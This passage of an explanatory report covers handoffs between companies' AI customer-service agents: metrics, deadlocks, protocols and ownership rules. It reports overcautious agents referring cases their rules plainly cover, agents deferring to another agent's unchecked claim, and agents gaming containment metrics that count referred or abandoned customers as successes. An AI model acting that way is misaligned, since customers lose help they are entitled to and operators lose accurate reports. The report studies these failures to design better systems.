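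These percentages come from agents running on older models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the small CodeLlama 7B, and later models may fail in other proportions. Each team of agents also had a single developer who could redesign it, whereas nobody can impose a redesign on both a retailer and a carrier. In ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended discussions without the chief executive agent's agreement. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive agent the final say, and task success rose by 9.4% with the same underlying model.

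### A reward for ending contacts

Many companies judge customer-service agents by how few conversations reach an employee. Assembled, which sells customer-support software, calculates two rates:

resolution rate = resolved cases / all cases

containment rate = (resolved cases + abandoned cases) / all cases

In its example, an agent handles 100 cases. It resolves 60 and hands 30 to employees, while the other 10 customers leave before getting a solution. The resolution rate is 60%, but the containment rate is 70% because it also counts the 10 customers who left.

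The *deflection rate* can be stricter, though its name sounds worse. Microsoft defines it, for agents built with its Copilot Studio, as the share of requests resolved through self-service rather than by escalation to a human. The rate therefore depends on what counts as resolved. Microsoft includes implied resolutions, in which the user doesn't respond and the agent's own logic determines that it succeeded. It classes a session as abandoned if it ends after 60 minutes of inactivity with neither a resolution nor an escalation.

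The software company Intercom has a similar rule for its agent Fin. According to Fin's documentation, the company assumes a resolution if the customer neither asks for the human support team nor replies negatively. In a forum discussion, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom explained that it bills for a resolution when the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help. Another forum post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), notes that Intercom cancels the resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, and asks whether anyone tracks customers who return by another route, such as telephone.

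A referral to another company easily counts as a success under such rules. The buyer reads "please contact the carrier", takes it for an answer, and leaves. Consider the retailer's agent from the earlier calculation, which accepts 50 of 100 missing-parcel cases and refers the other 50. If it completes the cases it accepts and nobody reaches an employee, its containment rate is 100%. If 28 buyers then return after a full round and get the same referral, the loop raises the number of contacts the agent has handled to 128 but leaves its containment rate at 100%.

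This can happen without anyone intending it, because managers who compare two versions of an agent by containment may keep the one that refers more readily. Referrals then rise after the company introduces a target or releases a new version, and many of the same order numbers reappear within days. In the transcripts, the agent refers buyers before asking the questions that would settle whose case it is. A replay may reveal little, because the reward had its effect earlier, when the company chose or trained the agent.

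A company could fix the measure by counting a referral as successful only once the receiver accepts the case, and by subtracting cases whose customers return. Microsoft's definition of first-contact resolution already requires that the customer not need to return within seven days. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a user asked Intercom to measure how many customers come back after an assumed resolution by Fin, and Intercom has marked the request as released.

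Early results can mislead, as the Commonwealth Bank of Australia found in 2025. In July it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot was reducing the number of calls. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* put these among 90 planned cuts. The Finance Sector Union disagreed with the bank's account in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed the decision and confirmed to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary. According to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025), the bank had expected 2,000 fewer calls a week, but the number rose. The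 public accounts don't establish whether callers whom the bot had failed were calling again or demand had grown for unrelated reasons.

Automation can still be useful despite these problems. Intercom reports that Fin resolves 67% of conversations on average, across more than 7,000 customer teams. This vendor figure may include assumed resolutions, but even if the customer had given up in a quarter of the conversations counted as resolved, half of all conversations would still have ended with a useful answer. The CFPB also accepted that chatbots can help with basic inquiries, which they do immediately and at any hour. When an agent refunds a small purchase at midnight, the case ends without a referral.

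Newer evidence on customers' experience comes largely from companies with a commercial interest in it. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a survey of 1,001 US adults commissioned by Parloa, a vendor of customer-service agents. Asked for their worst frustration, 25.9% chose a bot that didn't understand them and 13.4% chose repeated transfers. About 85% said they would probably accept an automated system that resolved their problem nine times out of ten. There seems to be little recent independent evidence apart from the complaints Resolver gathered, and no count of how many contacts marked "resolved" ended with the problem solved.

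### Excessive caution and deference

Sometimes an agent has a clear rule, the necessary authority and a full record, and refers the case anyway. It may be too cautious, and its scoring can make that caution rational. Suppose the company credits the agent with 1 point for correctly accepting a case, deducts 9 for accepting one that belongs elsewhere, and ignores referrals. If the probability that the case belongs to the company is *p*, the expected score for accepting is

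*p* − 9(1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9. The agent does best to refer a case that is 85% likely to be the company's own. If the company also deducts 8 points for referring a case that it should have kept, a referral scores −8*p* on average, and accepting becomes the better choice once *p* is above 0.5.

An overcautious agent refers cases that its written rule plainly covers, mentions uncertainty without naming a missing fact, and may decide differently when the company replays the case. The company should include plainly covered cases in its tests and count a needless referral as an error, just like a wrong acceptance. Caution can also make an agent check endlessly, which leaves the case waiting instead of referring it. In EntCollabBench, the model MiMo-V2-Flash kept rereading the same policy documents without reaching a decision.

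A separate habit is deferring to another agent's view without checking it. For example, the retailer's agent might write that a missing parcel is "a matter for the carrier", and the payment provider's agent might simply adopt that view. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined something close to this in debates between agents. The agents ran on open-weight models of varying size. They answered questions in subjects such as medicine and finance, saw one another's answers, and could revise their own. Pitre and colleagues classified the errors in 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer.

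In 94.9% of these debates, the agents failed to recover from an error or accept a correction, but that is almost by definition true of a debate that ends with a wrong answer. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But the agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and they kept to a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. Many of the failures emerged in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers.

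Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and correct answers held by a minority of agents lost more often. Letting agents look up evidence helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required several facts. The debates had right answers and no customers, so they are weak evidence of how often agents defer over referrals. But they suggest that an agent should check another agent's statement about responsibility against the rules or the delivery record, and that asking a third agent for its opinion may add little. The sign of deference in a log is that an agent changes its decision after another agent sends a message with no new facts. If the agent accepts the case in a replay without that message, deference probably caused the referral.

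The main results of EntCollabBench count against the idea that language models simply tend to pass work on. Yu and colleagues tested 12 models on 300 tasks that each required at least two departments. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 53% and GPT-5.4 about 42%. A recurring failure was that agents tried to continue alone, even when the instructions explicitly called for a colleague. Others delegated too early, or asked a colleague to update an article without supplying the new text.

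Yu and colleagues illustrate these failures with individual cases and don't count how often each type occurred. Every task required delegation, so the benchmark was better suited to catching agents that delegated too little than agents that delegated too much. The completion rate is also low partly because a task counts as complete only if every agent involved does its part. If three agents each succeeded independently 80% of the time, only about 51% of tasks would be completed.

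Delegation in the benchmark also differs from referral, because the agent that delegates gets the result back and keeps responsibility for the task. All 11 agents belong to one simulated company, and none has a budget to protect. The same model might do too much itself under those conditions and still refer customers readily when a referral ends its involvement. Excessive referral in customer service therefore probably comes more from companies' rules and rewards than from a general habit of the models. A blanket instruction to refer less could do harm, because an agent that already attempts work without the right tools would attempt more of it. Naming the case types that the agent must keep is safer.

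## Designing the handoff so that neither side waits for the other

An agent can have clear rules, the right permissions and a full record, and still do nothing because its next step depends on another company. Suppose the carrier won't open an investigation until the retailer sends a claim form, but the form requires the carrier's investigation number. Each agent waits for the other, and the case stops even though neither has refused it or referred the buyer elsewhere. Computer scientists call this a deadlock.

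### How a stalemate differs from a loop

A *wait-for graph* shows which organizations are waiting for each other. Each organization is a point, and an arrow from the retailer to the carrier means that the retailer can't continue until the carrier has acted. In the example, another arrow runs from the carrier back to the retailer, which completes a cycle, so the case stops. A referral map can also contain a cycle, but its arrows show where a case goes next, so the case keeps moving between the organizations.

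An organization outside the cycle can also be stuck. If the payment provider won't decide until the retailer has given a final answer, it will wait as long as the retailer does. A cycle is a stalemate only if each organization in it needs exactly what it is waiting for. If the carrier would accept a signed statement from the buyer instead of the retailer's form, the buyer can get the case moving.

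Some cases stall without a cycle, as when the carrier waits for a photograph from a buyer who has given up. A time limit on the wait helps with these cases as well as with strict stalemates.

A stalemate is harder to spot than a loop, which leaves a trail of short contacts and annoyed customers. In a stalemate, each company has one open file marked as waiting for the other, which looks like ordinary work in progress. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation*, a guide for companies that run several agents, warns that two agents can wait for each other indefinitely while every individual operation looks healthy.

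### Two processes that work alone and stop together

Companies can look for stalemates before they connect their agents. *Interorganizational Workflows* (van der Aalst, 1999) presents a method for processes that cross company boundaries. The method represents each process as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark how far a case has progressed. A task can start only when each of its input places holds a token. It uses up those tokens and puts new ones in its output places.

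The parcel claim might consist of the following tasks. Each company does its own in the order shown.

| Company | Task | What it needs from the other company | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Report the loss | Nothing | Loss report |
| Retailer | Fill in the claim form | Investigation number | Claim form |
| Retailer | Refund the buyer | Findings | Nothing |
| Carrier | Register the report | Loss report | Nothing |
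| Carrier | Open an investigation | Claim form | Investigation number |
| Carrier | Finish the investigation | Nothing | Findings |

The retailer's designers test its process alone by leaving out the carrier's messages. The retailer reports the loss, fills in the form and pays the refund, and the process ends. The carrier's process also ends when tested alone. When the two run together, the retailer reports the loss and the carrier registers it. Each side's next task then needs a message that only the other side can send, so both processes stop.

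Van der Aalst calls a process *sound* if it meets three conditions:

1. From every state that a case can reach, it can still reach the end.
2. When a case reaches the end, no unfinished work remains anywhere in the process.
3. Every task can happen on at least one route through the process.

In symbols, the first condition is that *i* →\* *M* implies *M* →\* *o* for every state *M*, where *i* is the starting state, *o* is the finished state and →\* means "can lead to". The combined parcel process fails this condition because the stalled state cannot lead to the finished state. It also fails the third condition because four of the six tasks can never happen.

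For *n* companies, the method requires *n* + 1 checks, one for each company's process and one for the combination. All are necessary. Van der Aalst gives an example of sound processes that fail when combined, and another of an unsound process that works in combination only because its partner's messages constrain it. The checks can be very slow for arbitrary processes, but for several common types the time grows only moderately with size, and standard software can run the checks.

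A refusal can also cause a stalemate if nobody reports it. Van der Aalst's *Loosely Coupled Interorganizational Workflows* describes a producer that orders parts from two suppliers and assembles them for a customer. In one version, a supplier whose part fails its quality check skips the delivery. The supplier's own process ends properly, but the producer waits forever for the part. A handoff therefore needs a message for every outcome, including the negative ones.

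The parcel claim is easy to repair once someone has found the cycle. The carrier can issue its number when it registers the loss report, or the retailer can leave that field of the form empty. But the combined check requires someone to see how each company's process depends on the other's messages, and companies tend to keep their processes private. The two companies may have to agree on a simplified version of their processes that shows only the messages and the order in which each side needs them.

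### What a soundness check leaves out

Soundness means only that a case can always finish. To conclude that it will finish, van der Aalst assumes that the people and programs making the choices don't loop forever. The models also leave out the data behind each decision and treat every option as possible.

A soundness check can rule out stalemates and still miss a deflection loop, because it assumes that an option that is always available will eventually be taken. Suppose the retailer and the carrier can each either accept a parcel case or refer it to the other. The combined process passes the check because either agent could accept the case each time it arrives. But if both agents apply fixed rules that exclude this parcel, they will refer it every time, creating a loop that a referral map would show.

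The result is weaker still when agents communicate in free text. Van der Aalst restricts the method to structured processes with a predefined set of tasks. An agent built on a language model can ask for a document that isn't in the design, or read "we are looking into it" as confirmation that an investigation is open. The check then covers a diagram that the agents no longer follow. Companies can recover much of the guarantee by letting the agents discuss a case freely but allowing only a few fixed messages, such as an acceptance with a case number, to change its status.

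Time limits complicate the mathematics because they require a way to cancel a wait. According to *Soundness of workflow nets*, a survey of the theory, a general procedure can decide soundness for basic workflow nets, but none exists for most extensions of them. If a handoff has only a few dozen possible states, though, a program can check each one.

### Deadlocks among language-model agents

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests how often language-model agents deadlock when they compete for shared resources. It uses the dining philosophers problem, a classic in computer science. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

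Each agent played one philosopher and could take the left or right fork, release what it held, or wait. A run lasted at most 30 rounds. It counted as a deadlock if every fork was taken and nobody had two, or if the rounds ran out before all the philosophers had eaten enough. The agents couldn't send messages in the basic version, which gave these deadlock rates:

| Model | All agents act at once | Agents take turns |
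|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random legal moves | 13% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 runs, so the ranking is uncertain, and GPT-5.2 may have done no better than chance. Random moves did well because all five philosophers were then unlikely to reach for the same side at once.

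Taking turns more closely resembles an exchange of messages between companies. Most of the models had no trouble with it, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 did, apparently because they waited by default. In the runs that Claude failed to finish, about 36% of its actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini. Its philosophers alternated between waiting and reaching for forks they couldn't get, and none of them put a fork down. Newer models may behave differently, but a handoff that depends on an agent being ready to act first seems risky.

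Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks, while all the agents still acted at once. One version set a fixed order, in which even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Another told agents to wait occasionally for a turn or two, to break the symmetry. There were no deadlocks in 20 runs of either version, although a true rate of up to 16% would be compatible with that result. The fixed order also produced many more meals, 0.73 per round against 0.28.

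Messages helped only if there were enough of them. One exchange before each move left the deadlock rate at 87%, while three exchanges reduced it to zero. Giving the agents a memory of earlier rounds made no detectable difference.

For the parcel claim, the fixed order could be that the carrier always issues its number first. This adds no work per case, whereas repeated negotiation takes time and model calls. The analogy is limited because the philosophers all ran on the same model, shared a goal and received their instructions from one research team. Two companies would have to agree on the order beforehand, and each might prefer that the other go first.

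### Polite repetition and forbidden conditions

*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) came closer to an encounter between two organizations with different interests. In 30 runs in October 2026, a team of agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to get a sales meeting with a simulated executive. Fixed rules determined whether the executive agreed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only wrote the executive's replies.

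Agents instructed to use ordinary sales tactics failed in all five runs. Their messages were fluent and relevant, but each repeated the same approach in new words. In ten further runs, the agents worked with written company rules and a "director" agent that chose a strategy for each message. They succeeded in three of these runs, always with the first message. In the other seven, they politely repeated themselves as before, and the runs cost 17% to 38% more. If an agent sends the carrier a well-worded request and it fails, rewording the request probably won't help much.

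A second scenario produced a deadlock. The executive insisted that the agents open a link to a confidentiality agreement. Their rules forbade opening it, so they correctly declined, but the executive kept asking. A similar deadlock could occur if the carrier wanted the buyer's bank statement and the retailer's privacy rules prevented its agent from sharing it.

In some runs, software detected this deadlock, erased the agents' conversation history and sent a prepared message. The agents got the meeting in all five runs that used a fixed message, and in none of the five without a recovery step. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the software ended the runs without recovery as soon as it detected the deadlock, and because Nakatsu and Wang had written the fixed message to satisfy the executive's known rules. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the message instead, all five attempts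 failed an automatic check of the wording, although a reviewing agent based on the same model had approved four of them.

The executive's rules allowed a meeting without the confidentiality agreement if the agents made a suitable offer. A company that sets a condition can state what it would accept instead, so that the other side doesn't have to guess. If it would accept nothing else, it should refuse the case outright, because leaving open a request that the other side can never meet would stall the case.

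### Insurers and hospitals

American health insurers use AI to review claims and requests for treatment, and hospitals use it to prepare claims and appeals. A denied claim is a decision that the hospital can appeal, and each appeal can end in an answer, so the process is not a stalemate. An appeal that contains a new test result gives the insurer a good reason to review the claim again. One that only rewords the previous letter resembles the polite repetition in the sales experiment. AI makes both denials and appeals easier to produce, which is a serious problem because there may be many more of each and patients may wait longer.

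In a real stalemate, the insurer's system might put a claim on hold until it receives "the relevant records", while the hospital's system waits for the insurer to specify which records are relevant. Each file would end with a request to the other side, and there would be no decision that anyone could appeal. There seems to be little public evidence of AI systems on both sides getting stuck this way. Such cases wouldn't show up in the number of appeals, since the claims never reach an appeal.

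### A handoff in four steps

In a good handoff, one company is always responsible for the next step, and every wait ends automatically. AWS describes a handoff as "a data contract before it is a workflow step", because both sides need to know in advance what the message will contain. Its guidance assumes that one company can set the alarms for all the agents, but separate companies have to agree on the time limits and on what happens when one expires. The limits in this table are examples.

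| Step | What happens | Time limit | Default if the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | The retailer sends a summary and a handoff number, and the carrier confirms receipt | 1 hour | The retailer treats the offer as refused |
| Answer | The carrier accepts, or refuses with a reason | 24 hours | The offer lapses and the retailer keeps the case |
| Record | The retailer sends the full record, and the carrier confirms that it can read it | 4 hours | The acceptance lapses and the retailer keeps the case |
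| Release | The retailer records the carrier as the new owner and tells the buyer | 1 hour | The carrier starts work, repeats its confirmation and contacts the buyer itself |

The offer should explain what the buyer wants, what the retailer has already done and what it is asking the carrier to do. AWS suggests a similar package and recommends a fixed, versioned format, so that the receiving agent can reject an incomplete offer immediately. The offer needs only enough detail for the carrier to decide whether to take the case, so the retailer can hold back the buyer's address history and messages until the carrier agrees.

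When the carrier accepts a case, it should say what it is taking on. It may agree to search for the parcel but not to pay for it, in which case the refund remains the retailer's job. When the carrier refuses, it should give the rule behind the refusal and say what would change the decision, for example "we investigate only after 48 hours, so send this again tomorrow." The retailer can then tell whether sending the case back is justified or pointless. After a refusal, the case stays with the retailer unless a separate rule on ownership assigns it to someone else.

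Silence counts as a refusal in this design. If it counted as acceptance, a case offered while the carrier's system was down would belong to a company that had never seen it. But treating silence as refusal gives the carrier less reason to answer promptly and lets it avoid work by ignoring offers, so the retailer should count how many lapse.

Messages can also get lost. If the carrier confirms that it has the record but the confirmation never reaches the retailer, both companies act as owner for a while. This wastes some effort, but it is better than having no owner. Eberhardt and Habiba point out that a system recovering from an interruption may also treat a repeated action as a new commitment. If every retry carries the original handoff number, the carrier can recognize the repeat and won't open a second case. Refunds should carry the number too, so that the payment provider can stop a second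 payment.

With these limits, one attempt at a handoff takes at most 30 hours. A cycle of waits ends when the first time limit on it expires, provided that the default action changes something. If the default were to send the same offer again, the handoff would loop slowly instead of stalling.

### The Publio–BeaBot trial

The Publications Office of the EU learned how much depends on the last step when it linked its chatbot, Publio, with BeaBot, the chatbot of the Belgian public service BOSA. Publio helps people find EU documents and legislation, while BeaBot answers questions about Belgian public services, including jobs. The trial was in French, the only language the two chatbots shared. The teams spent October 2024 on design and the next two months on development and two rounds of user tests.

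The trial covered five of BeaBot's topics, such as internships and how to become a civil servant. When a user asked Publio about one of them, Publio sent the question to a shared directory, where the language model GPT-4o mini compared it with a catalog of chatbots. The catalog included a mock German chatbot to test whether the directory could tell the countries apart. If the user hadn't mentioned a country, the directory asked for one. If the directory chose BeaBot, Publio asked for the user's consent, opened a conversation with BeaBot and passed messages back and forth. BeaBot's replies appeared in Publio's window with their own icon and color.

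Once an exchange with BeaBot had started, every message from the user went to BeaBot until the exchange was over. But BeaBot's interface had no signal to mark the end, so the developers wrote a list of BeaBot's closing and error messages into Publio's code. When BeaBot sent a message on the list, Publio took back control.

The workaround was enough for a trial but could easily break in regular use. If BOSA reworded a closing message, Publio would no longer recognize it, and the user's next question about EU legislation would go to BeaBot. If BeaBot used a listed sentence in the middle of an exchange, Publio would take over too early and leave BeaBot waiting for a reply. The Publications Office concluded that a standard interface needs an explicit end marker.

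The developers handled other failures better. If the directory was down, Publio continued with its own answers. If BeaBot returned an error, Publio told the user and resumed the conversation. A restart button also let the user leave at any time. These stated defaults each prevent an endless wait.

Two other features of the trial would cause problems for a parcel claim. BeaBot received only the user's original question, not the directory's follow-up questions or the user's answers. That did no harm when the missing answer was "Belgium", because BeaBot covers only Belgium, but a carrier would need to know what the buyer had already explained. BeaBot could also send only one reply to each message, so it couldn't send an update two days later. This also made the arrangement poorly suited to bringing in a human operator, who might send several messages in a row. The Publications Office recommends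 adding a connection over which either side can send messages at any time.

Two public chatbots exchanged live questions and answers after less than three months of work, which is an achievement. The tests used nine cases and a copy of BeaBot in a separate test environment, so they can't show how often Publio would miss an ending with ordinary users. BeaBot also never took on a case. The directory selected BeaBot to answer, and BeaBot could object only by returning an error.

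### What Agent2Agent provides

A common protocol could supply the end marker that BeaBot lacked. The most relevant one is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google developed. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes it as a way for agents in different organizations to communicate and coordinate. The newest version seems to be 1.0.1, from May 2026. Products can lag behind, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still list version 1.0.0 for a connector released on November 2, 2026.

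Mismatched versions can prevent two agents from working together, but the failure is visible. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, a request that doesn't name a version counts as version 0.3, and an agent that supports only 1.0 returns an error.

In A2A, one agent gives another a task, and the task is always in one of nine states. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, defines them. "Completed", "failed" and "canceled" are terminal states, so Publio could have used any of them to detect that BeaBot was finished. "Input required" means the agent needs more information to continue, and "rejected" means it has declined the task. A carrier's agent could therefore ask for a missing form or turn down a case without relying on the other agent to interpret its prose.

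These states cover only part of a handoff. "Submitted" means that the other agent has acknowledged the task but hasn't necessarily accepted responsibility for it. The definition of "input required" contains no deadline, so a task can stay in that state while the retailer waits for something else from the carrier. "Completed" refers to the task, whether or not the buyer's problem has been solved. If the carrier's agent treats its task as answering a question, it can send a tracking link and correctly report the task as completed. The companies would need their own rules on deadlines, reasons for rejection and who owns the case afterwards.

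*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) checks five protocols, including A2A 1.0.1, against six requirements for groups of agents that make decisions together. It finds that A2A partly supports membership but has nothing for deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, escalation to humans or audit. The gaps in escalation and audit matter even for a missing parcel, which doesn't require a vote. An agent can send an A2A task to another agent that has a person behind it, but the protocol doesn't define when it must. An official extension adds identifiers for tracing related messages, but not a log that would reveal tampering.

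A2A extensions can add new data and states, so companies could give each task an owner, a deadline and a default. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed a governance extension, even though the protocol had been public for more than six months. The Linux Foundation plans work on interoperability, agent registries and testing, which would help agents find and understand one another but wouldn't settle who owns a case.

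Even a complete set of states wouldn't ensure that both companies mean the same thing by them. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols and found good support for delivering and structuring messages, but little for clarifying a request or checking that both sides understood it the same way. Developers often leave this to the instructions they write for each agent. If "accepted" means "we will search for the parcel" to the carrier and "we will compensate you" to the retailer, the case will go wrong even though the protocol delivers the message correctly.

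### A shared record of the case

A shared record could settle some of these disputes by showing what each company agreed to. Eberhardt and Habiba list six requirements for such a record. Readers must be able to verify who signed an entry, and every request and decision must have an identifiable author. Entries need published formats, and an acceptance must point to the exact version of the offer it answers. Newcomers need a way to find earlier entries. The companies must be able to control who sees what.

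The link to an exact version would be especially useful for the parcel. Suppose the retailer asks the carrier to search, then adds compensation to the request. If the carrier's acceptance arrives just after the change, the record shows that it agreed only to the search. Eberhardt and Habiba make the same point about completed tasks in general. A successful check doesn't establish which version of an offer somebody checked, or whether the agent had authority to accept it.

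One attempt to meet the requirements used the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. The protocol has mechanisms that support the first five but can't control access to individual records. Anyone who can reach its distribution feed can read everything there, and a company that deletes an entry can't recall copies that others have kept. That would be unacceptable for a record with a buyer's address and payment details unless the companies added their own controls.

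Confidentiality also limits what companies can share. In the airline example, the shared record shrinks to a set of two-party records, one for each hotel. The remaining benefit would be mainly inside the airline, where an agent that joins late or restarts could reconstruct what had happened. A restarted agent did answer from reconstructed context in the sandbox, but Eberhardt and Habiba didn't measure whether this works better than separate records with equally good controls, and they propose an experiment to find out. For a parcel claim, it may be enough for each pair of companies to keep the signed offers and answers they exchanged, and for the current owner to keep the full history.

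## Naming an owner who cannot pass the case on

A refused handoff leaves the case with the retailer only if the retailer already owned it. If the buyer contacts the carrier first, the case may have no owner, and each company can decline it without breaking any rule. To prevent this, companies need a rule that gives every case an owner from the start and an agreement on what ends that ownership.

### The guarantee

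One named organization must be responsible for moving the case forward at every point from the customer's first contact until the final answer. That organization stays responsible until it resolves the case or another organization accepts the case.

A case must have exactly one owner at every moment between the first contact and the final answer, and ownership can pass from company *A* to company *B* only when *B* accepts. If a lost confirmation leaves two companies acting as owner, the one that accepted last is the owner, and the other stops once it finds out.

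Under this rule, a referral doesn't change who owns the case. The retailer's agent can suggest that the buyer ask the carrier for the scan details, but if the carrier's agent sends the buyer away, the retailer still owns the case. If the buyer never comes back, the retailer has to find out what happened.

The guarantee needs to define two phrases, or companies will satisfy it only on paper. "Move the case forward" could mean that the owner always has a dated next action on record and explains any missed date. "Resolve" should cover a refund, a found parcel, a withdrawal by the buyer, and a refusal that gives reasons and can be appealed. It shouldn't cover cases where the buyer stopped replying without ever getting a final answer. Because a refusal ends the owner's duty, the guarantee gives owners a reason to refuse too readily, so it only works alongside a decent appeal process.

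### Owning, working, paying and being liable

Companies may resist owning a case because they assume the owner has to do everything. In the parcel case, four roles can fall to different companies:

| Role | What it involves | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Keeps the case moving and answers the buyer | Retailer |
| Worker | Searches the depot and questions the driver | Carrier |
| Payer | Refunds the buyer now | Payment provider |
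| Liable party | Bears the loss in the end | Retailer or carrier, depending on the law and their contract |

The carrier can do all the searching while the retailer still owns the case. Mercari, for example, contacts the carrier on the buyer's behalf. The payer and the liable party can also differ, because one company can refund the buyer today and recover the money from another next month. Much of the argument between companies is about liability, which takes the longest of the four to settle and matters least to the buyer.

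### Five rules for choosing the owner

Suppose the buyer of a missing £60 parcel contacts the carrier first. The common rules for choosing an owner give different results.

| Rule | Who owns the parcel case | What it needs | Who carries the burden | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Carrier | A record of the first contact | Whoever is easiest to reach | Hide the contact page, or log the contact as a general question |
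| Last to accept | Nobody, until a company accepts | Explicit acceptance | Whoever is most willing | Never accept |
| Fixed order of priority | Retailer, if it is first on the list | An agreed list, and facts that everyone can check | Whoever is at the top | Claim to be a different kind of company, such as a marketplace |
| Neutral coordinator | The coordinator | Funding, staff and access to records | All members, through fees | Answer the coordinator slowly or incompletely |
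| Equal shares | Nobody, but each company pays £20 | A deadline, and a remedy that can be divided | Companies that owe nothing | Prolong the disagreement |

The four-step handoff uses the "last to accept" rule, which works well once a case has an owner. The rule can't determine the first owner, so it has to be combined with another one.

A coordinator would keep a case until someone else accepted it, whereas the routers in public chatbot networks have no further role once they have forwarded a question. That is attractive when every company has something to lose, but the coordinator has neither the delivery records nor the money, and a fee-funded body may cost too much for a £60 parcel.

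An equal-shares rule settles who pays, but not who must act. Three companies can each pay £20, but they can't divide a task such as a search in the same way.

Governments and insurers have used several of these rules for decades in disputes between people rather than AI agents. The legal texts specify duties and deadlines precisely but contain little information about how often the rules work. Canada's discouraging experience is the best documented of those considered here.

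### First contact: Jordan's Principle

In 2005 a five-year-old First Nations boy from Manitoba died in hospital while the federal and provincial governments were deciding who would pay for the specialized care he needed to live in a foster home. Jordan's Principle is named after him, as CHAT News Today's *Jordan’s Principle could have prevented Ontario suicides, rights tribunal says* recounts. It applies where a service is available to all other children but governments, or departments of one government, dispute which of them is responsible for a First Nations child. Under Indigenous Services Canada's *Definition of Jordan's Principle from the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal*, "the government department of first contact pays for the service" and can seek reimbursement after the child has received it.

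Under this rule, the family only has to contact someone. But for years the federal government interpreted it narrowly, applying it only to children with multiple disabilities who needed several service providers. The dispute also had to be between the federal government and a province, so a child caught between two federal departments didn't qualify.

In January 2016 the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal found this discriminatory. By its own later account, it ordered the government to stop applying its narrow definition and to implement the principle's full meaning immediately. In April it gave the government two weeks to comply, according to Indigenous Watchdog's *Current Problems*. Nearly a year after that, the tribunal found that Canada "continues to restrict the full meaning and intent of Jordan's principle", as quoted by OKT Law (2017), a Canadian law firm. A third compliance order followed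 in May 2017. According to CNW's *Government of Canada Still Failing First Nations Children* (2017), a press release on the ruling, the tribunal concluded that the government was still following its 2009 to 2012 approach, which caused delays, gaps and denials of service.

The official definition now covers disputes between departments, and the tribunal also ruled in 2017 that the principle can apply when there is no dispute. In a similar rule for agents, the duty should begin with the contact, because an organization could avoid a duty that depends on a dispute by not having one. For example, a carrier's agent that tells the buyer to contact the payment provider hasn't disputed anything, and its log will show a helpful answer.

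The 2017 orders also set deadlines, normally 48 hours for a request concerning one child and 12 hours if it was urgent. Demand later outgrew the government's capacity to decide requests, and in November 2024 the tribunal ordered it to deal with the backlog. Naming an owner doesn't ensure that the owner has enough staff, but it does mean a tribunal can order someone to clear the backlog. No one could issue such an order when families are sent between departments that each consider the other responsible.

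For private companies, the bigger weakness of assigning ownership by first contact may be that it penalizes good service. Suppose the retailer offers a chat agent at all hours and the carrier removes its contact page. The retailer then becomes the owner of nearly every missing parcel, including those the carrier's drivers lost, and the carrier doesn't have to refuse anyone. A government department can also avoid cases by being hard to find, but a company has competitors and more reason to try.

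Making the first organization contacted the owner also lets customers choose who owns their case. Buyers who learn that one payment provider refunds quickly will start there, whatever went wrong, which is expensive for the provider unless it recovers the money.

### A fixed order: American health plans

Many Americans have two health plans, such as one from their own employer and one from their spouse's. Each plan would prefer the other to pay first. According to the Oklahoma Insurance Department's *Coordination of Benefit Guidelines* (2019), one reason for regulating which plan pays first is to avoid the claim delays that result when plans use incompatible provisions.

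State regulators use a model regulation from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The Kansas Insurance Department's *Policy and Procedure Relating to Coordination of Benefits* (2016) adapts it. One plan is *primary* and must pay as if no other plan existed. The other is *secondary* and may reduce its payment so that the two together don't exceed the allowable cost. Leaving out special cases, such as children of separated parents, the first of these rules that applies decides which plan is primary:

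1. A plan that covers the patient as an employee or policyholder comes before one that covers the patient as a dependent.
2. For a child whose parents live together, the plan of the parent whose birthday falls earlier in the year comes first.
3. A plan for active employees comes before a plan for people who have retired or been laid off.
4. A patient's regular plan comes before one that continues the coverage of a former job.
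5. The plan that has covered the patient longer comes first.
6. If none of these settles it, the plans share the allowable cost equally.

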